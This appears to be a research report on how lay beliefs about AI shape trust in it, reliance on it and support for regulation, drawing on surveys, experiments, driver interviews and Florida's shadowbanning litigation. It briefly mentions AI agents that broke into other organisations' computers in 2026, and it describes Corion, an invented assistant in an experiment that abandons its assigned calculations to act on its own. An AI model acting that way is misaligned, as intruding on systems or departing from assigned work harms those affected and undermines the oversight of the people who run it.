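Folk theories can make people trust AI too much or too little, and sometimes the same person does both. A driver who thinks the car can't see over the top of a hill sensibly takes the wheel there. A chatbot user who thinks a "high confidence" label means the software has double-checked its answer may wrongly stop checking. Beliefs about how AI works seem to affect which tasks people trust it with more than how much they use it overall.

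### Trust that fits the system

Two engineering researchers, Lee and See, defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a paper on everyday chatbot use, separates this attitude from reliance, the decision to use a system's output. Trust is well placed when reliance matches how often the system is right.

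Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time about cooking and 60% of the time about whether two medicines are safe together. Someone who follows all its advice relies on it too much for medicines, while someone who looks up every recipe in a cookbook relies on it too little, though they lose only time. A user whose reliance matched the chatbot's accuracy would check every answer about medicines rather than follow six out of ten, because they can't tell which six are right.

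### The machine heuristic

The machine heuristic is a mental shortcut, the assumption that a result must be objective and exact because a machine produced it. People can apply it to a system they know nothing about, and it often works, for example with calculators. It works badly for software that has learned from biased records or that composes plausible text. The Dutch adults who told Zarouali and colleagues that algorithms are always neutral may have been relying on this shortcut.

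The same belief can make people trust a machine with one job and not with another. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), a study of AI-led interviews, one participant expected a bot to "stick to a script" and thought it suitable where nobody should deviate from one. Another thought it might reduce favouritism towards people who have something in common with the interviewer. But a third felt that an AI interview meant the company hadn't made time to sit down with people. The researchers separate beliefs about how the bot works, which better information could correct, from objections to delegating the task at all, which would remain even after an accurate explanation.

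In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecast better than a human, which they called algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which they called algorithm appreciation. Both findings can hold if people start with high expectations of algorithms and quickly lose them. Someone who believes that machines are exact may take a single error as proof that a particular machine is broken, but forgive a human forecaster for the same error.

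Later research suggests both findings are less general. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, a 2026 review, links appreciation to analytical and predictive tasks, where machines seem objective or consistent. People are reluctant to accept AI for moral decisions because they think it lacks empathy and moral understanding.

People may also reject a better algorithm without any false belief about how it works. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* reports nine studies with 4,820 participants, in which each additional unit of error bothered people less than the one before. If an algorithm's forecasts are always 4 points off, while a human forecaster is exactly right half the time and 10 points off the other half, the algorithm has the smaller average error (4 points against 5). But a miss of 10 may not feel much worse than a miss of 4, so people may prefer the human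 for the chance of a perfect answer.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 American adults to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone and 14% on a human alone, while 81% wanted both. This is weak evidence of aversion to AI, because it is reasonable to hope that a second reader will catch different mistakes.

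### How many mistakes people expect

If people thought machines were nearly perfect, they would expect very few errors. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) reports a survey of 3,086 people chosen to represent the adult population of Germany. It asked about Schufa, the agency whose scores help German landlords and lenders decide whom to accept. Respondents estimated how many of 100 insolvent people Schufa would wrongly rate as solvent, and said how many such mistakes would be acceptable. They answered the same questions about solvent people wrongly rated as insolvent. A random half of the respondents then answered similar questions about computer programs that predict reoffending, suitability for a job and healthy living, while the other half answered them about human experts.

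Very few people expected perfection. On average, people thought about a quarter of the programs' decisions were wrong, and they expected roughly as many mistakes from the experts. So people believed in the exactness of machines much less than the machine heuristic suggests, at least when interviewers asked for numbers.

The researchers could check two of the estimates against published accuracy figures, for Schufa and for COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending. These figures measure the chance that a program gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who defaults or reoffends than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. The researchers converted each respondent's two error estimates to the same scale, so someone who expected 20 mistakes per 100 for each kind of error got 0.80.

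| | Schufa (credit) | COMPAS (reoffending) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Average estimate | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| People who overrated it | 45.5% | 61.0% |
| People who underrated it | 33.0% | 24.9% |

Most people clearly underestimated the errors of COMPAS. The average estimate for Schufa was about right, and fewer than half of people overrated it, so the paper's title is too strong on this point.

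However, the comparison probably makes people look better informed than they were. The published figures sum up a program's performance at every cut-off between high and low risk, while respondents estimated its mistakes at only one. Suppose the scores of people with and without the predicted outcome follow bell curves of equal width. At the cut-off where the error rate is the same for both groups, a program rated 0.81 misclassifies about 27 of every 100 people in each group, and one rated 0.68 misclassifies about 37. Respondents' average answers implied only about 20 and 25.

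People who overrated the programs were more likely to have been to college than those who judged them correctly. Those who underrated them had less education, lower incomes and more experience of unemployment. The researchers suggest that educated people see more AI marketing, and that poorer people may have good reason to distrust technology that could harm them, but did not test either idea.

People did not necessarily accept the programs they overrated. On average they would tolerate an error rate of only 5% to 7%, and neither program comes close to that. Even a program that met this standard would mostly flag people who pay their debts. About 21 in 1,000 Germans default in a year, and the program would correctly flag 20 of them and wrongly flag 58 other people.

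### AI as magic

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found in most of its seven studies that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it. Yet when researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI, then rated how much they would rely on a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not use it) to 5 (hand in its text unchanged). Each additional correct answer was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, or about half a point for every ten answers. Among 1,006 American adults, each additional correct answer was associated with a preference for AI over a human that was 0.10 points weaker on a seven-point scale. In a third group of 401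 people, those with lower scores also reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months.

Tully and colleagues attribute the link to AI seeming magical to people who don't know how it does things like write a poem. Low scorers agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" and reported more awe. In the group of 1,006, they estimated that this feeling accounted for 0.01 to 0.03 of the 0.10. In a separate group of 1,000, the link was weaker and the feeling could account for all of it.

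The last study is the best evidence for this explanation because it varied the tasks at random. Half of its 1,006 participants judged tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet. The other half judged tasks such as checking facts for a news outlet. Low scorers were keener than high scorers to give AI the tasks that seem to need human qualities, but less keen to give it the other tasks.

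In the group of 1,000, low scorers rated AI as less capable than high scorers did and feared it more, yet were slightly more willing to use it, so their willingness doesn't simply come from trusting AI too much. The researchers measured what people knew but didn't teach anyone, so they can't show that learning about AI would put people off. Careless respondents could also have caused the result, since people who click at random get low test scores and may look keener on AI than they are. In the student study, 42% failed an attention check, though the result held when the researchers left them out.

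In polls, by contrast, people with more education or more self-rated knowledge of AI trust its answers more. In a November 2025 survey for NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 61% of Americans with a degree had at least some trust in information from AI, against 41% of those with no more than a high school education. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 26% of people who said they knew "a good amount" about AI trusted its information at least most of the time, against 12% of those who knew hardly anything. Education and self-rated knowledge aren't the same as a test score. But these results may fit the last of Tully's studies, because giving correct information is closer to checking facts than to writing an opinion piece.

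### What the car can see

Partly self-driving cars show the effects of folk theories more directly, because the driver has to keep deciding whether to rely on the system. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* is based on interviews with 16 American drivers who had owned such a car for at least six months, 12 of whom had Teslas. In most of these cars, the software can steer and control the speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

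*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) counts autonomous driving among the tasks where users must decide whether to trust a system as a whole. These drivers instead trusted the system on some roads and not others, mostly depending on what they thought it could see.

One driver said that his car tended to brake near the top of a hill, and thought this was because it couldn't see the road beyond. Another had watched a painted lane line run underneath a concrete barrier at a construction site, and made it a rule to take control whenever that happened. A third believed that the system struggled with crowds, and kept it switched off near busy tourist boardwalks. Such theories protect drivers by helping them anticipate a failure in time to prevent it, even if the theories are wrong about the software. If the car brakes near the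 top of hills for some other reason, a driver who takes over there is just as safe.

A folk theory is more dangerous when it leads the driver to expect that the car will cope. One man had seen his car swerve around a deer, but also drive straight through large boxes and potholes. If he concluded from one deer that the car sees animals, he might react too late to the next. The driver who described the hill felt so comfortable on highways that he joked you could "sing and dance and eat dinner in there" with your hands on the wheel. He found other driving with the system exhausting, because he had to be ready to grab the wheel at any moment. But drivers also encountered missing lane markings and sudden braking on fast roads.

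The drivers' theories didn't explain "phantom braking", when the car slows sharply for no visible reason. One woman suspected the shadows of overpasses after her car braked at 75 miles an hour with traffic behind her. The man with the hill theory guessed that the cause was an optical illusion, but admitted that he hadn't worked out "the latest bout". His phrase suggests that the problem comes and goes, perhaps with software updates, in which case even a correct theory might not stay correct.

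Theories also explain only some of the moments when people take control. The same man said that most of his takeovers were accidental, because he touched the brake by reflex in a corner. The researchers relied on what drivers remembered and did not compare the theories with recordings or with the software, so the interviews can't show whether drivers with better theories had fewer close calls.

### Using a chatbot without trusting it

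About half of American adults (49%) had used a chatbot by February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and about a quarter used one daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In the Quinnipiac University Poll a month later, 51% had used AI to research topics that interested them, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. At least 30% of adults, then, had used AI for research without trusting it that much.

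Part of this gap comes from the wording of the question. Someone who trusts a chatbot for recipes but not for medical advice can truthfully answer "only some of the time" and still use it every day, and that trust may be well placed. When NORC offered a milder option, 80% of daily users said they had some or a lot of trust in AI's information, compared with 20% of people who never used it. Still, a fifth of daily users had little or no trust in it.

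People also use chatbots for reasons other than accuracy. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted teaching assistants more than AI but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. The chatbot was always available and didn't judge them. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), most people who had asked a chatbot about health wanted quick advice, and some had trouble affording or getting care. People who can't see a doctor may have no other way to get an answer, even a doubtful one.

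*What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026) found no significant direct link between students' trust in chatbots and their intention to use them. The link was only indirect, because students who trusted chatbots also found them more useful and easier to use. The researchers suggest that students with little trust spend more effort on checking, which makes the chatbot less helpful.

People who choose to use a chatbot also don't necessarily rely on its answers. In a study of industrial decisions, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), people were often more willing to use a chatbot than a dashboard of charts because it answered directly. When asked which they would use if confidence were what mattered, their preferences shifted towards the dashboard. Some participants asked the chatbot the same question again to see whether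 its answer changed.

People who distrust AI may simply check its answers more. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users and found that most said they verified answers at least some of the time, mainly by looking elsewhere or inspecting the sources. But people may overstate how carefully they check. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants could not look anything up, and they readily accepted a chatbot's wrong answers.

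### Beliefs, experience and the company

None of these studies compared people's beliefs about how AI works, their experience with it and their trust in the company within one group, so any ranking of the three is partly a matter of judgment.

Beliefs seem to explain a fairly small part of how willing people are to use AI. Judging by the statistics that Tully and colleagues report, knowledge test scores accounted for 0.5% to 10% of the differences between individuals. Such scores don't measure folk theories, and a different measure might explain more. But the videos in Chen's experiment changed people's picture of AI and still moved average trust by less than half a point on a seven-point scale.

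Evidence about a system's performance probably counts for more when people can get it. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some also saw a label about the chatbot's confidence or sources. The labels had a small effect on trust, which vanished once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers whatever the label.

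People learn less from everyday use, because chatbot users often never find out that an answer was wrong. Daily users trust AI much more than people who never use it, but this doesn't show how much experience affects trust, since people who already trust AI are more likely to use it. Using a system can also mislead people. Some people in Springer and Whittaker's experiment had a higher opinion of a program when they couldn't see how it worked, and a control that does nothing can make users feel slightly more in charge.

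Trust in the company is even harder to judge. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports a CNN poll in which 69% of Americans trusted AI developers "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users. Half the country uses chatbots, so this distrust evidently doesn't keep many people away. It may still affect what they tell a chatbot, or whether they believe it on subjects where the company has a financial interest, but a national percentage can't show this.

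Folk theories should therefore matter most where mistakes are hard to see. A driver whose car brakes at shadows notices at once and can revise their theory or switch off the system. Someone with a wrongly low credit score may never learn of the error, so whether they challenge the score depends largely on what they already believe about how such scores work.

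## What rules do people want, and does that depend on what they think AI is?

Most Americans want stricter rules for AI, including most of those who use it heavily. People who think AI is dangerous want rules more than people who don't. There is much less evidence that beliefs about how AI works affect support for rules. In the most direct experiments, people who read about an AI that acts by itself thought AI was more harmful but were no more in favor of banning it.

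### A human to make the decision

The Rutgers-led National AI Opinion Monitor surveyed 5,154 American adults in July 2026. Of these, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

Opinion was more one-sided on decisions that can change someone's life. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or priority for medical treatment. For each of these decisions, 45% to 54% thought AI should play no part. Only 34% would let AI assist a human in deciding who to hire, and only 26% in deciding who gets parole.

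Most people also wanted to know when AI is judging them. About 76% said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, the same share said companies should disclose when it makes decisions about customers, and 77% said schools should disclose when it evaluates students. Fewer than 6% disagreed with any of these requirements.

Unlike Rutgers, the Annenberg Public Policy Center recruits its panel at random, and it found a similar majority with a different question. In June and July 2026, 68% of its 1,320 respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said it had done about the right amount, and 8% said it had done too much. The share who said "too little" had been 65% in the spring, a difference small enough to be chance.

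Johns Hopkins University's *Even People Who Trust AI Want Rules for It* reports that over 70% of Americans want to be able to deal with a human instead of an AI in medical, legal, educational and government settings. Regular users, novices and people in both main parties supported this and other proposed rules.

### Do people want rules because they don't understand AI?

Unfamiliarity with AI does not seem to be the only reason people want rules for it, because most heavy users want more regulation too. In the Annenberg survey, 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month said the government had done too little to regulate it, as did 70% of light users and 63% of heavy users. The eight-point gap between non-users and heavy users could be due to chance.

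But people can use AI every day without understanding it. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all respondents. Yet daily users judged only 49% of twelve statements about AI correctly, against 48% for the whole sample. So users' support for regulation does not, on its own, rule out ignorance as the reason.

People can use AI often without approving of it. Among employed adults, 31% said their job required them to use AI, and 48% of daily users said they were worried about it.

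For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. In every country, people on average agreed that AI requires regulation. People who knew more about AI agreed more strongly, as did people with more education, which is the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance were behind the demand for regulation.

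However, the knowledge test had only three questions, whose answers were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes. Someone who follows the news could get full marks without knowing whether a chatbot learns from its conversations. The result therefore shows that well-informed people want rules, but not how correctly understanding how AI works would affect their support for rules.

People with technical training may differ from other well-informed people. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) compared 3,524 American adults with 425 students who had just finished a graduate course in AI. The students were more supportive than the public of using AI, but no more supportive of regulating it. Most of them had worked in computing or another technical field, so their jobs may explain the difference as well as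 their knowledge does.

### People who like AI also want rules

People's general attitude to AI explains less of their demand for regulation than one might expect. In the surveys that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues ran in 2021, people who expected AI to bring benefits were more willing to see it used but no less willing to see it regulated. Support for use and support for regulation were both linked to broader values, including aversion to risk, scepticism of technology, and how much people thought individuals should look after themselves. The researchers assumed in their statistical model that values cause attitudes, so the study can't show that they do.

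An experiment in May 2024 gives better evidence of cause. Some Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, others read one on its risks, and a control group read neither. Both articles covered subjects such as medicine, jobs, education and public safety. All three groups saw a one-sentence definition of AI. The analysis included 3,036 people, who answered on seven-point scales.

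| | Expected effects of AI on daily life | Importance of federal regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Article on benefits | 0.40 more positive | No significant change |
| Article on risks | 0.80 more negative | 0.21 higher |

Bad news about AI makes people want more regulation, though the increase was only about a quarter as large as the change in their expectations of AI. Good news made them more optimistic without reducing their demand for rules, which makes sense because people can like a technology and still want it to be safe.

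The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they could not filter the control group this way because it had no article to read. The groups that read articles may therefore have contained a larger share of careful people, who may want more regulation regardless of what they read. But the filter also applied to readers of the positive article, who did not want more regulation than the control group, so it is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

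Other news may affect support for regulation differently. In an experiment about AI's effects on the environment, good news did reduce support, while bad news increased it. Neither experiment can show how much a particular belief matters, because each article made several claims at once. The article on risks, for example, mentioned errors, surveillance and unfeeling robots.

### Party

In late 2024, 56% of Democrats in the Rutgers surveys were confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans. By August 2026 this had reversed, with 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans confident. But 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation in 2026, so at least 13% of Republicans must have been confident in AI and also wanted strict rules.

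The gap between the parties is much wider in the Annenberg survey, where 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. The wording probably explains much of the difference between the surveys, because Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had done, while Rutgers asked what they would like to see. A Republican was president at the time of the Annenberg survey, so some Democrats may have been expressing their opinion of him.

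Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between support for regulation and left-right ideology, which they measured by asking about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government. Americans who vote for different parties can therefore agree that AI needs rules, though they may disagree about which ones.

### Fear of losing a job

In the spring of 2026, Annenberg also asked people whether they worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours to AI. The table compares their answers with what the same age groups said about regulation.

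| Age | Worried about their job or hours | Government has done too little |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 70% |
| 30–49 | 44% | 57% |
| 50–64 | 28% | 65% |
| 65 and over | 8% | 73% |

Support for more regulation was lowest in the age group most worried about work and highest in the group least worried about it. Most people over 65 have retired, so something other than their own pay must explain their answers. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that support for regulation did not vary with occupation.

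Comparisons between age groups can hide a link between individuals' worry about their jobs and their support for regulation, and the two do go together when parties are compared. Democrats were more worried about their jobs than Republicans (35% against 21%) and more likely to want regulation. People may also worry about other people's jobs. In the summer survey, 58% expected AI to have a negative effect on employment over the next ten years. More expected it to harm children's safety online (61%) and privacy (69%).

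In an experiment by Heinrich and Witko, reading about AI replacing workers increased support for regulation, but only among people who knew more about technology (cited in Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*). Perhaps they found the threat easier to believe.

Beliefs about jobs may have more effect on the kind of policy people want. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, who asked whether AI would replace or help workers and how it would affect things such as prices. People who saw AI as a threat favoured policies to delay or prevent job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans on some systems. Those who expected it to help workers preferred spending on education and retraining.

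This is one of the clearest links between a lay theory of AI and a policy preference. But the theory is about what companies will do with AI, not how the software works. The beliefs also differed by party, so people may have taken both their theory and their policy preference from politicians they already supported.

### Distrust of companies and of government

Gallup reports that most Americans have little or no trust in businesses' use of AI. Someone who thinks a company will cut corners has a good reason to want rules, whatever they think AI is.

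In a 2023 survey of Americans by Bullock and colleagues, people who trusted AI or AI companies were less inclined to support slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. People who trusted the government or saw greater risks in AI were more inclined to support these measures.

Lundgren and Tallberg, however, found that neither trust in technology firms nor trust in government made a significant difference in their seven countries. The results may differ because Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing or stopping development, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI "requires regulation". A person who trusts the companies could agree that AI needs some rules and still oppose a slowdown. Perceived risk predicted support in both studies, so it is a more dependable explanation than trust.

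Distrust of the government doesn't seem to stop people from wanting it to regulate AI. Only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI, the lowest share in any country surveyed, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap between AI insiders*. It also reports that 41% of Americans feared federal regulation would not go far enough, while 27% feared it would go too far. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys mainly from North America and Europe, also found general support for regulation but low to middling trust in both firms and governments.

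People also differ on who should govern AI. *Who is responsible?* (2024) surveyed 525 American adults about how much responsibility governments, companies and individuals have for governing it. Those with ethical concerns about AI tended to give responsibility to the government. Both ethical concerns and trust in AI were associated with seeing companies as responsible. Trusting AI may lead people to rely on companies to govern it, but the study surveyed people only once, so it can't show which came first.

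### If people think AI controls itself

People who believe that AI runs itself might want more rules because it seems dangerous, or they might think rules are pointless because nobody can control it. In 2019, 54% of Dutch adults thought that algorithms work without human influence.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) tested whether autonomy makes people want restrictions on AI. American adults read one of two descriptions of Corion, an invented smart assistant that does calculations and searches for information. In one, Corion can't turn itself on and doesn't act independently. In the other, it turns itself on when a breeze cools the room, drops its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat instead. Participants then rated how harmful AI in general might be and how strongly they supported bans on advanced AI.

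In the first experiment, with 254 people, the independent Corion raised perceived harm by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Support for bans was about a quarter of a point higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Two larger experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, again found more perceived harm and no significant change in support for bans.

The likely reason Corion's independence didn't detectably raise support for bans is that it didn't frighten people very much. People who thought AI more harmful did support bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58 across the research. But by a rough calculation from the largest experiment, Corion's independence raised perceived harm by only a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. Even if fear of harm causes support for bans, and the correlation of 0.58 shows its full strength, support would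 have risen by about 0.06 of a standard deviation. The experiment was too small to detect that, but large enough to make any effect of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation unlikely.

The questions may also have missed the rules people would want for an independent Corion. They covered bans on things such as AI-enhanced humans, which have little to do with an assistant that chooses its own reading. Nobody asked whether Corion's owner should have to monitor it or be able to switch it off. Participants also spent only a few minutes learning about one invented machine, which may affect their views on regulation less than a belief they have held for years. Pauketat and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who read about an autonomous robot became more supportive of halting robotics research. Whether beliefs about AI change the rules people want may therefore depend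 on the machine and the policy.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who thought AI's consequences for society were unpredictable more strongly preferred rules that put safety before innovation. This fits the idea that uncertainty makes people want protection, and it gives no sign that uncertainty makes them give up on rules. But people can think AI's consequences are unpredictable without thinking that AI controls itself. Someone may believe that software does exactly what its makers tell it and still not know how it will affect society.

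Surveys also suggest that the belief can't account for most of the demand for regulation. In the Wisconsin survey of October 2025, 33% of Americans disagreed that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do. If opinion was similar in the summer of 2026, when 68% said that the government had done too little, at least half of those who wanted more regulation did not reject that statement. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) also reports that 40% of Americans see generative AI as very or extremely risky for society, though only 23% see it as that risky for themselves. People can see such risks even in a tool that does what its owner wants, if they object to the owner's aims.

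Pictures of self-willed machines don't seem to change people's minds about AI policy. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, researchers showed Americans pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films, or no picture, along with a sentence for or against AI. The pictures did not influence opinions about developing, funding or banning AI. The sentences had a modest effect, with 55% of those who read a warning supporting AI development, compared with 59% of those who read a hopeful sentence.

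An earlier American survey, like the Wisconsin one, described AI in a way that may have made it seem autonomous. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that respondents first read that AI can perform tasks or make decisions "without explicit human instructions". Judging by the Corion experiments, such wording probably has a small effect on how dangerous AI seems and little or no effect on support for bans.

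None of these studies asked people whether they thought rules could work, so they can't test the fatalistic prediction that believing AI is uncontrollable makes people give up on regulation. Researchers would need to ask separately whether AI needs controlling and whether anyone can control it. Someone who thinks AI needs controlling but that no one can do it might tell a pollster that AI "requires regulation" and still see no reason to vote for it.

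### What a question about "regulation" leaves out

Saying that AI should be regulated leaves open what the rules should do, who should write them, whom they should bind and how much people should give up for them. Lundgren and Tallberg tried to answer some of these questions with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Each respondent compared pairs of proposals for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they would strengthen safety or innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

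Respondents chose proposals for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. The gaps on who should write the rules and at what level were about a quarter as large. All these gaps slightly understate people's preferences, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same feature, so it couldn't affect the choice. By a rough calculation, when the proposals differed on one of these features, people picked safety over innovation about 60% of the time and government over firms about 53% of the time.

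The public therefore has a clear preference about the purpose of the rules, but is almost evenly split on who should write them. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred governments, while Brazilians slightly preferred firms. For AI in the workplace, people overall had no clear preference. Most polls on "regulation" are worded as if the government will do the regulating, so they can't measure this doubt.

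The wording of simpler questions can also mix several opinions. Rutgers asked people to choose between strict regulation "because of its potential risks" and minimal regulation "to promote innovation". A business owner who wants strict rules so that customers will trust her AI products fits neither option. Answers to Annenberg's question about whether the government has done enough depend on what people think it has done, but only about 1% did not answer or weren't sure. When Annenberg asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 33% were unsure. The questionnaire may have made it easier to say "not sure" to the question about who should lead, but the contrast suggests that many people firmly believe more should be done without having decided who should do it.

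Questions about particular rules are more informative, but people can endorse a rule without considering its drawbacks. Hardly anyone objects to making companies disclose their use of AI. Support for human appointments might fall if people knew they would mean a longer wait. Some people may also prefer a remedy they weren't asked about, such as making companies liable for damage, which most of the British public supported in August 2026.

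Folk theories may matter most when people choose between specific rules. Someone who thinks that programmers write every rule in a chatbot might want a law that orders the company to find the bad rule and delete it. Someone who thinks that the chatbot teaches itself might want inspectors to keep testing it after release, or a ban on systems that change in use. Both would tell a pollster that they want AI strictly regulated, so the poll results would not show their disagreement.

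## When have folk theories moved lawmakers?

Florida offers the best evidence that a folk theory can lead to a law. Its legislators believed social media platforms were suppressing conservatives, and said so when they passed a law against it in 2021. The link between folk theory and law is looser for England's 2020 exam grades, the EU's rules for gig work, and the AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026.

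Politicians acted in all of these cases, so the cases can't show how often a popular belief about AI leads to no action. A belief may also precede a law without causing it. Politicians may already have wanted to confront the platforms, or an injury may have been bad enough to produce a law whatever people thought had caused it.

### Hidden censorship in Florida and Texas

Shadowbanning means hiding or demoting a user's posts without telling them. Platforms do reduce the reach of some posts without removing them, so it is reasonable to suspect shadowbanning. The disputed theory is that platforms do it to one political side. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, cite a representative American survey on how people decide that a platform has shadowbanned them. People most often relied on a fall in their likes, views and other numbers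 (44%), followed by checking from a second account (42%).

In 2021, after several platforms suspended Donald Trump, Florida and Texas passed laws to restrain them. Florida's law barred large platforms from banning political candidates and required them to apply their own standards consistently. Texas's law barred platforms from removing or demoting posts because of the opinions they expressed.

Two trade associations sued, and courts blocked most of the Florida law before it took effect. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court sent the Florida and Texas cases back because the lower courts had not considered all the ways the laws could apply. But it also wrote that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what to put in a feed, and that Texas could not interfere with those choices just because it preferred a different mix of messages.

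Judge Robert Hinkle of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida then had to decide whether the Florida case needed a trial. In his *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026), he wrote that the governor's signing statement and many legislators' remarks showed "rather clearly" that the law was meant to curb the platforms' "purported liberal bias". That is unusually direct evidence of a belief behind a law, though politicians may also say such things because their voters believe them.

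The state's lawyers relied on a different folk theory. They argued that algorithms decide what each user sees, without human involvement. Hinkle answered "Not so", because people write the platforms' standards, build the algorithms that apply them, and keep a great deal of content off the site. The argument had a legal purpose, because the Supreme Court had left open how it would treat a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. A state therefore has more room to regulate if it can show that nobody's judgment shapes the feed. But the argument undermines the case for the law, since software that no person influences can't be carrying out its owners' political wishes. Hinkle noticed a similar problem with the rule on consistency, since it would be hard to call any decision inconsistent if an algorithm programmed in advance made them all.

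The law also banned "shadow banning algorithms" and "post-prioritization" for posts by or about candidates. It defined prioritization as placing a post ahead of or below others, which covers every post in a feed. Hinkle called compliance "literally impossible" unless a platform shut down. The state replied that the clause required chronological order, though its text does not say that. Hinkle refused to decide the case without a trial. Washington County News' *Tech law fight continues into 2026* reported that he had scheduled the trial for 8 September.

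Research on Twitter gives little support to the theory behind these laws. Ibrahim and Girmay describe a study that compared ranked feeds with those of a random group of users whose feeds Twitter had left unranked. The ranking algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of the seven countries studied. Another team repeatedly tested about 25,000 American accounts and found that shadowbans were rare and mostly affected accounts that behaved like bots. These results don't cover other platforms, or Twitter in other years, but they suggest that lawmakers misjudged which accounts were usually targeted.

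One of Florida's rules would have required platforms to explain their actions against a user's posts, which would have helped suspicious users. An appeals court thought the rule unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court later set that ruling aside. The appeals court accepted another rule requiring platforms to disclose view counts, but many users already have these counts and draw the wrong conclusion from them.

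The federal government has taken up the same theory. According to Broadband Breakfast (2025), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into content moderation in February 2025 and invited comments from people who had been "shadow banned". The FTC can learn from these comments how many people suspect suppression, but not whether they are right. In *Fake News*, a 2026 law paper, Lambert and Cooper dispute the premise that the big platforms systematically and unjustifiably suppress conservative views. Insurance Journal's *FTC Probing YouTube Over Social Media Policies* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the FTC was investigating how YouTube had policed its content but had not sued. YouTube had openly removed posts about vaccines and Covid-19 that it judged to be misinformation, so people who object to those removals are complaining about a known decision rather than a suspected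 demotion.

### TikTok after the sale

In January 2026 the same suspicion appeared on the other side of American politics. On 22 January, TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, handed control of the US business to a joint venture whose investors include Oracle, the company of Larry Ellison, an ally of President Trump. Within days, users reported that TikTok was suppressing videos about immigration raids, the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and Alex Pretti, a protester shot dead in Minneapolis. Some saw no views on their posts. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, said "TikTok is now state-controlled media" (Reason, 2026).

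According to the Associated Press' *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026), TikTok said a power cut at a US data centre had caused bugs, including one that showed creators zero views on videos people had watched. If so, people who took the zeros as a sign of a shadowban had good reason to be alarmed, but the number was wrong.

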